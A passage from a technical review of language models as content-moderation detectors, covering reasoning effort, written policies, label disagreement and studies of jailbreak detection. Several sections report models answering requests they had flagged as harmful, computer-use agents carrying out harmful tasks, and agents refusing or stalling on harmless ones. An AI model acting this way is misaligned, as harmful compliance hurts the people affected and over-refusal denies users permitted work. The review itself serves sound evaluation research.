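The reasoning guard's scores were polarised, like those of the models in the Apple study. Na found that 99.8% of the guard's scores were at zero or one, and at a false-positive rate of 1% the guard kept only about a tenth of its detection rate.

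These guard models learned to imitate reasoning that GPT-4o had written after seeing the correct label. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o3 to reason, so the guard models' failure to benefit from copied explanations may not apply to o3. The results for QwQ-32B and K2-Think are more relevant to o3 because both are general-purpose reasoning models.

### Paired tests on disguised harm

Most of the items in these experiments are openly harmful or harmless. ToxicChat and WildGuardTest include some jailbreaks, but neither the Apple study nor GuardReasoner gives separate results for them. Reasoning could therefore help on disguised requests without noticeably changing the averages.

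One paired test does include disguised harmful content. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) gave four general-purpose models three versions of an instruction. The simple version listed ten categories of harm, and the detailed version defined them with examples. The reasoning version added four steps to the detailed one: analyse the request, look for violations, consider context and intent, and make a final judgement.

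The fair test of reasoning compares the reasoning version with the detailed version, since both include the policy text. GPT-4o's F1 on WildJailbreak rose from 0.819 with the simple instruction to 0.909 with the detailed one, then fell to 0.897 with reasoning. Comparing only the simple and reasoning versions would credit reasoning with a gain that came from the policy text.

The table shows the change from the detailed to the reasoning version. The first three score columns give F1 on jailbreaks, and the next gives F1 on PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, where a lower score means more false alarms. The last column gives the average time per item in the jailbreak tests.

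| Model | WildJailbreak | Advanced jailbreaks | Long jailbreaks | Harmless lookalikes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.909 → 0.897 | 0.961 → 0.949 | 0.541 → 0.506 | 0.962 → 0.956 | 1.5 → 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.862 → 0.895 | 0.915 → 0.949 | 0.482 → 0.625 | 0.957 → 0.821 | 0.6 → 1.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.927 → 0.895 | 0.990 → 0.988 | 0.574 → 0.769 | 0.867 → 0.857 | 4.5 → 8.6 |
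| Mistral Large | 0.929 → 0.842 | 0.963 → 0.789 | 0.584 → 0.610 | 0.882 → 0.825 | 1.6 → 8.7 |

Reasoning did not consistently help. GPT-4o became slightly worse on every set in the table, and Mistral Large became much worse on two of the three jailbreak sets. Gemini caught more jailbreaks but also flagged many more harmless lookalikes, so reasoning may only have made it more likely to flag any input.

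The best evidence of a real benefit from reasoning is Claude's result on long jailbreaks, which bury or scatter the harmful instruction in a long text. Claude's F1 rose by almost 20 points, while its score on harmless lookalikes fell by one point. The instruction to state what the user is asking for may have helped Claude find the request. But the reasoning version also included instructions to consider benign interpretations and legitimate purposes, so it added criteria as well as reasoning steps.

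Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, which sells a competing safeguard. This matters more for their ranking of products than for their comparison of two instructions on the same model. The main limitation is that all four models are ordinary ones from before o3, and prompting a model to reason in steps is a weak substitute for training it to reason.

Pramod and colleagues found a half-point gain when they told Gemma 4 to think step by step. This is the closest paired result for harmful tasks split over several requests. The poor result for o3-mini on split tasks came from an unpaired comparison.

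### Changing the amount of reasoning

Many reasoning models have an effort setting, typically low, medium or high. Changing only that setting would show how reasoning effort affects o3, GPT-5 or a recent Claude model as a detector, but there is no known test of this kind on harmful content. The available experiments measure either another kind of judgement or whether the model itself refuses harmful requests.

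*LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation* (2025) varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and gpt-oss models while they judged software tests. GPT-5 was 1.53 percentage points less accurate at low effort than at high, and cost 70% less. With more effort, the average error of GPT-5 nano, the smallest version, rose from 9.7 at low to 17.0 at high, and the errors of gpt-oss-20b also grew. Because higher effort is not a safe default even for an ordinary grading task, a developer would have to test each model separately.

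Reasoning models use more reasoning tokens on difficult moderation decisions. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people and models compared the offensiveness of two posts. When both posts contained the same slur, people took about 69% longer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used 109% more reasoning tokens. The study did not restrict the models' reasoning, so it does not show whether less reasoning would make their decisions worse.

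The most encouraging evidence that reasoning helps with disguised harm comes from a test of refusals. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) split harmful requests into fragments that a model had to put together. With no other text around the fragments, gpt-oss-120b responded safely in 72% of cases at low reasoning effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. The gains were largest when the fragments were hardest to combine.

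The paper also examined the reasoning of the smaller gpt-oss-20b. At low effort, most of its unsafe responses occurred when it combined the fragments correctly but did not recognise the resulting request as harmful. More reasoning effort might help a detector recognise such harm. But a model could also respond more safely by refusing more requests of every kind, and the results cited here cover only harmful requests.

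*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) also tested harmless requests and reported less favourable results. The study compared four open models with thinking on and off, using 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts and 32 answers per prompt in each mode. For between 70% and 97% of the prompts, the majority outcome (refusal or compliance) was the same in both modes. Thinking did not improve any model on both harmful and harmless prompts. It made gpt-oss-20b refuse more often, while Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more often.

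Ri and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict the outcome from the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. Its AUC was between 0.84 and 0.95. Much of the decision was therefore present before the model had written any reasoning. This resembles Na's result for guard models, but Ri and colleagues studied how models answer requests, and a model may correctly label a request as harmful and still answer it.

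Other tests of model behavior also give mixed results. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports that thinking increased the share of harmful answers that three Qwen3 models gave to 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts. For the largest model, the share rose from 30.9% to 41.5%. In *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), the effects varied for most models, but Claude Sonnet 4 gave fewer harmful answers in most categories with thinking enabled.

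High reasoning effort can also prevent a model from finishing. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer on harmful tasks and harmless versions of the same tasks. When the researchers raised GPT-6.1 Sol's effort from low to high, harmful actions fell from 3.6% of runs to 0.2%, but the share of harmful tasks that the agent never finished rose from 26.0% to 94.7%. The share of harmless tasks it completed fell from 83.6% to 24.2%. It mostly looped until it reached the step limit. A detector only has to return one word, so it may be less prone to this, but a test of reasoning effort should still report missing verdicts separately.

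## Tests against written policies and human labels

Most of the comparisons so far assume that each test item has one correct label. That is reasonable for a plain request for a bomb recipe, but for much of the content moderators review, the label depends on whose definition of harm applies. A detector's score on such content measures its agreement with that definition.

### One text, several correct labels

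A researcher can leave the definition of harm to the model, supply a written policy, or use the majority view of human annotators. Suppose someone posts: "A man on the bus told me that people from my country are vermin. Nobody said a word."

| Standard | Label |
|---|---|
| A policy against attacking people for their nationality | Allowed, because the writer reports an attack and doesn't make one |
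| A children's forum that bans dehumanising language, including in quotations | Violation |
| The majority of three annotators without a policy | Whichever label two of them choose |
| The model's own norms | Unknown until someone runs the model |

A detector that allows the post is right under the first policy and wrong under the second. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) therefore defines the task as estimating the probability that content $C$ violates a given policy $P$. *Case as Judge* (2026) presents a collection of 50,000 annotated notes in which a change of policy alters 10,000 labels. A detector that kept applying the old policy perfectly would be wrong on a fifth of the collection.

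Human labels also vary under a fixed policy. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky according to its policy. Two researchers judged every post independently, and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.813. Kappa corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ that two people would reach by chance:

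$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If both researchers flagged about 30% of the posts, as the final labels suggest, a kappa of 0.813 means they agreed on roughly 92% of all the posts. They labeled as safe 16% of a sample of posts that Bluesky had moderated, and labeled as harmful 35% of a set of similar posts that it had not moderated.

Published test sets can contain labels that conflict with a given policy. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot answer that recommends cinnamon and raw egg to treat diabetes. The JailJudge dataset labels the answer safe, but the researchers count it as unsafe under the safety policy of MLCommons, an AI industry consortium, because it presents dangerous misinformation as fact. They found such cases by examining items on which their detector disagreed with the published label, so the cases don't show how common these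 conflicts are.

### OpenAI's test with several policies at once

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two versions of its gpt-oss models trained to reason from any policy a developer supplies. They were trained for moderation, so they are not zero-shot detectors, but they do not rely on a fixed list of categories as most guard models do. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares them with the original gpt-oss models, gpt-5-thinking (the reasoning model that succeeded o3), and Safety Reasoner (a policy-reasoning model that OpenAI uses internally).

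In the main test, the model receives several policies together and labels each text under all of them. For $N$ texts and $m$ policies, with correct labels $y_{ij}$ and the model's labels $\hat{y}_{ij}$, multi-policy accuracy is

$$A = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_{ij} = y_{ij} \text{ for every } j = 1, \dots, m\right]$$

The bracket counts as 1 if every label for that text is right, and as 0 otherwise. A model that gets four policies right and one wrong scores the same as a model that gets all five wrong. OpenAI also tested the models on its 2022 moderation set and on ToxicChat. All scores are in percent:

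| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

Even the best model got at least one label wrong on almost half of the texts, although all six models have an F1 of about 76% to 83% on the public sets. Much of this gap comes from the scoring, which counts a text as correct only if every label is right. If a model judges each policy correctly with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it gets all $m$ labels right with probability $p^m$. OpenAI does not state how many policies it supplied. With five, a multi-policy accuracy of 46.3% would correspond to about 86% on each policy, and 32.5%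 to about 80%. So the 14-point gap between gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-120b could come from a difference of only six points per policy. Errors probably cluster on difficult texts, in which case the accuracy per policy would be lower than these estimates.

The measures also differ because F1 ignores harmless items that the model correctly lets through, while multi-policy accuracy gives them full credit. The public scores are limited by how closely the prompt matches the labels. For ToxicChat, OpenAI wrote a short prompt adapted from its internal policies, but other people had labelled the data by their own standard. A model that applied OpenAI's prompt perfectly could therefore lose points where the two standards differ.

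The multi-policy test is the better evidence of whether a model can follow detailed rules. On this test, the extra training raised the larger gpt-oss model's score by 13.8 points and the smaller one's by 11.5. The two original models scored almost the same, although one is six times the size of the other. OpenAI calls it "especially surprising" that the safeguard models beat the much larger gpt-5-thinking, but the smaller one leads by only 0.4 points, and OpenAI doesn't give the sample size needed to judge such a small gap. The policies and expert labels are also OpenAI's own, which may favour models it trained on similar material. On ToxicChat, which used a short, simple prompt, gpt-5-thinking scored slightly higher than both safeguard models.

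OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and says that training a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks. It gives no figures for this, but tests at TikTok provide some.

### How wording changes the verdict

*Optimizing GPT for Video Understanding* (Beliaev, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o as a zero-shot detector on TikTok videos. The model received frames, a transcript, captions, hashtags and TikTok's policy for one category, then gave its reasoning and a score from 0 to 100. The test covered seven categories, with at least 500 videos each, half of them violations. Some categories, such as clickbait and static images, concern quality more than harm.

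TikTok had trained production classifiers for four of the categories, and they outperformed GPT-4o on all four. On shocking content, usefulness and clickbait, they led by 0.06 to 0.10 in AUC. The gap was much larger on nudity and sexually suggestive content, where GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.73 and TikTok's classifier had 0.95. Half of the videos in that test set were violations, and GPT-4o missed about 82% of them (41% of the whole set).

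When the researchers cut the policy for this category from 4,023 words to 96, GPT-4o's AUC rose to 0.79. The share of missed violations fell from about four fifths to about two thirds, while the false-positive rate rose from almost zero to about 2%. A lower threshold could have produced the same change in error rates but not the higher AUC, which shows that the model also ranked the videos better. Beliaev and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o compares videos with the specific cases in a long policy and gives a low score when none match. They also caution against attributing the difference to length alone. GPT-4o reached an AUC of 0.91 with a 934-word policy on shocking content, but only 0.79 with an 80-word policy on static images.

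For clickbait, the researchers divided a 713-word policy into eight subcategories and asked GPT-4o for a score on each. The mean, maximum and weighted sum of the eight scores all worked better than asking a single question. The weighted sum also beat the production model at high precision, but fitting its weights requires labelled videos, so it is not purely zero-shot.

More policy text improved the models' labeling of Bluesky posts. Majumdar and colleagues divided the platform's policy into short label descriptions (242 words), the reasons behind the rules (1,574 words) and detailed rules with exceptions (1,198 words). Bluesky doesn't publish its human moderators' rules, so the researchers took the detailed rules from Hive, a company whose classifiers label some of Bluesky's content. With label descriptions alone, the models flagged far more posts than the human annotators had. The detailed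 rules roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25%.

The two studies agree more than they seem to, because in both the model flagged less when it had the more detailed policy. This caused many misses on TikTok's balanced test set, but only 2.7% of the random Bluesky posts were harmful, so avoiding false alarms mattered more there. The TikTok test also used an older model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and newer models may handle long policies better. Even so, a longer instruction in BELLS-O made GPT-5.2 less accurate and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more accurate, so a developer can't assume that one policy text suits every model.

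With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 on the random Bluesky posts, GPT-5.6 had 0.41, and Bluesky's moderation system had 0.22. These scores depend on very few harmful posts, about 27 in a sample of 1,000. Gemini found about 18 of them and wrongly flagged about 15 other posts. Bluesky's system found only 12% of the harmful posts but flagged no harmless ones, so an operator who removes posts automatically might still prefer it. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, most of which were harmful, Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6 both had an F1 of 0.92.

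Practical advice on writing policies for models mostly comes from experience. In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (2024), Willner and Chakrabarti, who led trust and safety work at OpenAI and civic integrity work at Facebook, recommend defining every key term. If a hate-speech policy doesn't list the groups it protects, they report, a model may leave out gender or start protecting hobbyists. Order matters too, because a model tends to assign a text to the first category that fits. They place common categories, often permitted content, near the top, along with categories where a miss would be serious. They also list exclusions before inclusions. They give no measurements to support these recommendations and concede that the resulting documents are repetitive and hard for people to read.

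Even a carefully written policy can be ambiguous. The sample policy by Willner and Chakrabarti has a mild class called "contextualized hate", for hateful language inside a passage that is not itself hateful. The bus post fits this class. But the policy also requires the model to choose the most severe class that applies, and a more severe one covers text that "asserts or implies" that a protected group is less than human. A literal reading could put the post there because the quoted insult asserts this, so two models could both follow the policy and return different labels.

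### Changing the rules without retraining

The main argument for policy prompting is that an operator can change the rules by editing text. Suleymanov and colleagues give the example of a health company that wants to allow general wellness advice but not diagnoses or prescriptions. A guard model that had learned to flag all medical advice would need new labelled data and retraining.

The CourtGuard system first retrieves the policy passages most relevant to a text. One copy of a language model then argues that the text violates the policy, a second argues that it doesn't, and a third acts as judge. The judge gives two scores from 1 to 3, one for the policy violation and one for the practical danger. A total of 5 or 6 counts as unsafe, 4 as borderline, and 2 or 3 as safe.

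To test whether CourtGuard could apply different rules, the researchers replaced its safety policy with Wikipedia's policy on vandalism and gave it 100 edits, half of them vandalism. CourtGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b each labelled 90% correctly, compared with 86% for plain gpt-oss-20b. This is good evidence that such a system can apply rules far from its original subject, but weak evidence that the debate is useful, since CourtGuard beat the plain model by only four edits and did no better than a single model trained to follow policies. Many of Wikipedia's rules and discussions were probably in the models' pretraining data, so a company's unpublished rules would be a harder test.

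Suleymanov and colleagues also tried the system on 33 privacy and copyright cases under European law. A legal expert reviewed its reasoning and verdicts and agreed in 31 cases (93.9%). The expert saw the system's reasoning before giving an opinion, which makes agreement more likely than if both had worked independently.

A detector's score can also depend on how closely the policy matches the labels. CourtGuard, running on gpt-oss-20b, reached 84.0% accuracy on JailJudge with only the MLCommons policy and 88.7% with OpenAI's usage policies added. The model, the debate and the test items stayed the same, so the broader rules were probably closer to what JailJudge's annotators had counted as harmful.

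Trained guard models can be difficult to adapt to a new policy. On the random Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.14 for Llama Guard and 0.44 for the general-purpose model on which it is based. Llama Guard still scored lower when given the full policy. Training on one list of harms seems to have made it less responsive to another, although gpt-oss-safeguard shows that a developer can also train a model to follow new policies.

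A system can also store its policy as past decisions. The CaseLaw system in *Case as Judge* retrieves similar posts from a library and classifies the new post by a vote over their labels, so an operator can change the policy by editing the library. Its developers trained the retrieval model on 100,000 annotated notes, so the method isn't zero-shot, but that model stays fixed when the policy changes.

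### What a few examples add

*Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* reports that adding labelled examples to the prompt improved accuracy. With instructions alone, four general-purpose models labelled YouTube titles with 65% to 70% accuracy on a test set split evenly between harmful and harmless videos. With 8 to 14 examples, the best models reached about 78%. The number of examples within that range made little difference, since GPT-4o mini scored 78.2% with eight and 78.1% with fourteen.

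The method needs many more labels than those figures suggest, because a program searches a labelled collection for examples that cover the same features as each new title. It places the most relevant examples closest to the title. A gambling video, for instance, comes with examples about gambling. Examples selected this way probably help more than eight fixed ones would.

Definitions improved accuracy far less than examples did in this study. Adding descriptions of the harm categories to the prompts for GPT-4o mini raised accuracy by at most 0.37 points. The examples may have helped more because they showed how the annotators applied categories such as clickbait, which short definitions don't fully explain.

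The labels also make the 78% harder to interpret. Each video's final label was the majority of three votes, one from domain experts, one from crowdworkers and one from a GPT model. The experts agreed with the final label on 91% of videos, but the crowdworkers' majority agreed on only 61%, where guessing would give 50%. Since a GPT model cast one of the votes, GPT-based detectors may have had an advantage.

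Other studies found little or no gain from examples when the model already had a detailed policy. Beliaev and colleagues found that examples brought no significant improvement on TikTok videos. On the random Bluesky posts, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.59 with the best selection of past decisions and 0.60 with the written policy. The examples roughly tripled the cost and duration of requests, and open models took more than six times as long. Collecting examples may therefore bring little benefit to an operator with a good written policy. Examples are more useful where moderators have made many decisions but nobody has written down the rule behind them.

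### Specialised rules and vocabulary

Professions have rules that a general idea of harm doesn't cover. Disclosing an employee's medical history is judged differently in a human-resources department than in a social media post, and a program with a security hole may contain nothing that looks harmful. In *GuardSet-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policies in eight fields. They used uncensored language models to write texts that break each rule, then produced harmless counterparts on the same topics.

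Eighteen of the 19 detectors in their comparison are guard models or moderation services. The other is a guard that runs on GPT-4o. The table sets it beside the 3-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite Guardian, one of the strongest trained guard models in the test. The scores are F1, in percent:

| Source of the rules | Guard running on GPT-4o | Granite Guardian 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Messaging platforms | 76.8 | 71.1 |
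| Finance | 85.9 | 90.4 |
| Cybersecurity | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| Law | 71.0 | 80.2 |
| Education | 62.9 | 80.0 |
| EU AI Act | 50.8 | 67.9 |
| Code generation | 49.0 | 63.8 |

The GPT-4o guard was better on social media but fell well behind on education, the EU's AI law and code. On code it found only 33.1% of the violations. Its precision there, calculated from the F1 score and the detection rate, was about 94%, so it rarely flagged harmless requests and its errors were mostly missed violations. GPT-4o may not treat insecure or biased code as harmful unless it is given a rule against it. Granite Guardian was also far from reliable on code, despite its specialised training.

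Technical vocabulary can also conceal a harmful purpose. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, give the example of a request for ways to hide high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so hiding a high one makes the asset look safer than it is. Their test has 2,275 such items from finance, medicine and law. On the prompts, OpenAI's moderation service had an F1 of 0.5%, Llama Guard 3 had 71.1%, and WildGuard, the best existing guard model, had 84.4%. Their own model, also called ExpGuard, was trained on data made in the same way and reached 93.3%.

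General-purpose models do not appear in this ranking because they supplied the labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max each reasoned step by step and chose a category, and the researchers kept an item only if at least two models chose the same category. People with banking experience then checked the financial items. They agreed very closely with the models, with a kappa of 0.89 on prompts and 0.98 on responses.

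This suggests that capable general-purpose models can understand professional jargon well enough to recognise harm in it. The figures probably overstate how well the models would do as detectors, because the experts were co-authors who audited existing labels rather than labelling the items themselves, and the filtering had already removed items on which the models disagreed. The agreement figures are also for three models combined, so any one of them could do worse. No experts checked the medical or legal labels.

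### Disagreement between models and bias between groups

If an operator doesn't give a model a written policy, changing models may also change the definition of harm. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, measured this for hate speech. They combined 125 groups, 55 hateful phrases and 70 optional incitements into 958,500 sentences, so that every group appeared in the same statements, and added 378,750 positive and neutral sentences as controls. Seven systems rated the sentences: four zero-shot detectors (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services, and Google's Perspective API. The researchers gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech because they wanted to study the models' own standards.

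Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. Among the zero-shot detectors, they ranged from 0.569 for GPT-4o to 0.797 for Mistral Large. For identical attacks on "woke people", GPT-4o gave an average of 0.464 and Mistral Large 0.739. These gaps do not always mean different verdicts, because each system has its own scale and threshold, and a 0.5 from one can mean the same as a 0.7 from another.

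Fasching and Lelkes therefore also asked the general-purpose models for a yes-or-no verdict. For each model and group $g$, they fitted a logistic curve that relates the score $s$ to the probability of a "yes":

$$P(\text{yes} \mid s, g) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_g + b_g s)}}$$

The curve crosses 50% at $s = -a_g / b_g$, which is the model's effective threshold for that group. These thresholds differed between groups in every general-purpose model, so none treated all groups alike. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had thresholds near zero for some severe slurs, so they labeled nearly every sentence containing those words as hate speech. Mistral Large had a threshold of about 0.4 for Christians and about 0.5 for Asians. OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services each seem to use one threshold for all groups, but their scores for the same statement vary by group.

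Hateful sentences about sexual orientation had the highest average score across all systems, 0.822, followed by race at 0.786 and gender at 0.769. Sentences about levels of education averaged 0.557 and those about interest groups 0.500. Whether these differences are bias depends on the policy. Many hate-speech rules protect people for their race or sexuality but not for their hobbies, so a detector that follows them should score the groups differently. It is harder to justify different thresholds for Christians and Asians on policy grounds.

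The control sentences show over-flagging more clearly. For positive sentences without slurs, most systems had average scores below 0.02, so mentioning a protected group rarely triggered the general-purpose models. Perspective and Mistral's moderation service averaged about 0.1. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to positive statements about members of the Ku Klux Klan. The group's name alone may have caused these scores, though many operators would want praise of the Klan flagged.

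The systems' scores differed most on friendly sentences that contained slurs. When a sentence praised Black people but referred to them by a slur, Claude gave scores between 0.855 and 0.998, and OpenAI's moderation service gave scores between 0.018 and 0.142. Claude's scores fit a policy that forbids slurs in any context, while the lower scores could fit a policy that allows people to reclaim slurs for their own group. A rule that flags all such uses would also remove posts by members of the groups it is meant to protect.

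The study has no human labels for comparison, so it measures disagreement rather than error. The two researchers have begun to compare the models' judgements with people's, according to the Annenberg School for Communication, where they work. The study's sentences come from templates and lack the context of real posts. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences that contained slurs. A more recent paper, *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026), attributes differences between models in hate-speech detection more to "censorship-as-deployed" than to safety alignment in isolation.

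A written policy reduces such disagreement but doesn't remove it. With Bluesky's full policy, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 usually gave the same label. Majumdar and colleagues asked both models to name the rules that supported their verdicts on posts that Bluesky had moderated. When the models agreed, they cited similar rules, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between how often each model cited each rule. When they disagreed, the correlation fell to 0.58. On posts that Gemma 4 called rude and Qwen3.5 called safe, Gemma 4 tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen3.5 the exceptions to it.

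The citations may be justifications the models produced after reaching a verdict, so they don't prove which rule decided it. They can still help a policy team find rules that conflict, much as GPT-4's disagreements with experts did in OpenAI's 2023 process for refining policies.

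## Whether a model acts on its own judgement

A model can label a request harmful and then answer it. Researchers measure how often this happens by asking a model in one conversation whether a request is harmful, then sending it the request in a new conversation. The result matters to operators who want the same model to screen requests and answer them.

### Four combinations of judgement and conduct

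| | The model answers | The model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| It labelled the request harmful | Incoherent: it provides what it flagged | Coherent |
| It labelled the request harmless | Coherent | Incoherent: it refuses what it cleared |

The incoherence rate over $N$ requests is

$$I = \frac{n_{\text{flagged, answered}} + n_{\text{cleared, refused}}}{N}$$

A coherent model can still be unsafe. For example, it might classify a request for a bomb recipe as harmless and then supply the recipe. Incoherence can cause harm when a model complies with a request it classified as harmful, but only frustrates the user when it refuses one it classified as harmless.

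In 2025, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reported incoherence on about 30% of prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than 50% for Mistral Large and Grok-2. Its abstract describes these as cases in which a model answered a prompt it had flagged, but its chart also counts cases in which a model refused a prompt it hadn't flagged. Some prompts were harmless or borderline, so the figures don't show how often the models gave dangerous answers. A model that answered everything would have an incoherence rate equal to the share of prompts it flagged, so a rate above 50% may mean little more than that the model flags many prompts and refuses few.

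### Newer measurements

*Prefix Probing* (December 2025) reports that on about 5% of harmful prompts, the model recognised the risk and still produced a harmful response. This newer measure leaves out harmless prompts and counts only harmful responses, so the difference from the earlier 30% is not evidence that the rate fell.

A model can respond to a harmful request without doing harm. For example, it might respond to a question about how to get into a neighbour's network by explaining why this is illegal and suggesting that the user ask for the password. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) found that only about 8.5% of the prompts drew a harmful response from any of seven models, and that harmful responses were often specific to one model. A study that counts every non-refusal as harmful will therefore exaggerate how often models respond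 harmfully.

Users can also supply harmful material as part of a harmless task. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, gave nine models 1,357 harmful texts with instructions to translate, summarise or otherwise work on them. When the task was translation, the models produced harmful output for an average of 51.2% of the texts. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also often continued with such tasks.

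When the instruction included a safety check, the models produced far fewer harmful responses. This suggests that they often fail to check the material unless told to. However, Chu and colleagues labelled the responses with OpenAI's moderation service, which matched human labels only about 80% of the time. Some of the output may also be legitimate, since a moderator or police officer might need a threat translated.

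### Computer-use agents in SEAM

The agents in *SEAM* work from screenshots, on tasks where no single page reveals the harm. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page says she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and another says the session is in a hot tub at 40 °C. In the harmless version, the water is at 32 °C. The researchers built 600 such scenarios and read the outcomes from the booking site's logs.

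General-purpose models from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, Zhipu and Moonshot carried out the harm in 70.9% to 91.6% of runs without thinking and in 17.5% to 51.9% of runs with thinking. They also completed at least 91.8% of the harmless versions, showing that they could do the work. When the user's instruction stated the danger in one sentence, the share of runs in which they carried out the harm fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%.

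In a side test, a gpt-oss model received all the pages of each task at once and flagged 85.7% to 93.3% of the harmful tasks, depending on where the personal fact appeared. That model never acted as an agent, so this result shows that the pages contained enough evidence but does not show incoherence. A better test gave the pages to the agents' own models and asked whether to proceed or stop. The table combines each verdict with what the same model did on the same harmful task:

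| Model | Flagged, carried out | Flagged, not carried out | Cleared, carried out | Cleared, not carried out | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no thinking | 189 | 88 | 165 | 8 | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, thinking | 200 | 219 | 27 | 2 | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, no thinking | 203 | 124 | 116 | 7 | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, thinking | 69 | 364 | 9 | 3 | 16.2% |
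| GLM-5.3-Flash, thinking | 164 | 241 | 38 | 7 | 38.0% |

"Not carried out" includes runs in which the agent chose a safe alternative or never finished.

Thinking made DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash safer but slightly less coherent. With thinking, it carried out 227 harmful tasks, compared with 354 without, but it also flagged many more tasks, so there were more verdicts that its actions could contradict. The incoherence rate alone is therefore a poor measure of safety. The verdicts without thinking were also less informative, because the two DeepSeek models flagged 38% to 44% of the harmless versions, compared with 9% to 15% for the three models with thinking.

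Models from Anthropic and OpenAI mostly avoided the harm. Claude Opus 5.5 at low effort carried out none of the harmful tasks, and it stopped and named the risk in 90.3% of those runs. It did the same in 16.0% of the runs on harmless tasks, so some of its safety came from excessive caution. GPT-6.1 Sol at low effort also rarely did harm. It stopped and named the risk in 57.3% of the runs on harmful tasks and reached the step limit in another 26.0%. The comparison of verdicts with actions covers only DeepSeek and GLM models, so there is no incoherence rate for Claude or GPT.

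### Rules that models state for themselves

A broader version of the comparison uses a model's stated policy on a whole subject. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models when they would refuse or comply with requests in each of 45 categories. A judge model sorted each stated rule into one of three types: absolute refusal, refusal with exceptions, or a rule that also depends on how the user frames the request. Mittal then tested the same models on published prompts without showing them their stated rules.

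The consistency score is the share of prompts on which a model did what its rule predicted, averaged over the categories. The refusal rates are for clearly harmful prompts, in their original wording and in altered versions such as dialect or translation:

| Model | Consistency | Refusals, original wording | Refusals, altered wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.800 | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.545 | 67% | 23% |
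| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.294 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.245 | 56% | 19% |

The closest evidence here about o3 is the high score for o4-mini, because OpenAI released the two reasoning models together. But o4-mini gave no usable rule in 13 categories, and the score leaves these out. If they counted as zero, its score would be 0.568, barely above GPT-4.1's. Mittal also ran the models through Microsoft's Azure service, which blocked some requests, and the audit counts these blocks as refusals by the model. Azure's filter may therefore account for some of o4-mini's apparent consistency.

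The low scores don't always indicate dangerous behaviour either. DeepSeek-V3.1's stated rule was to refuse all requests for religious proselytising, but it then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. Most operators would object to the rule more than to the post. The setup may also have encouraged strict rules, because the prompt included a warning that the models' responses would be tested.

Scoring is another weakness. The first stage searched responses for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counted any substantial response without one as compliance. If the list contains only English phrases, it would miss long refusals in Chinese and exaggerate the drop on altered prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 was also the judge as well as one of the audited models, although a second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with 86.7% of its rule classifications.

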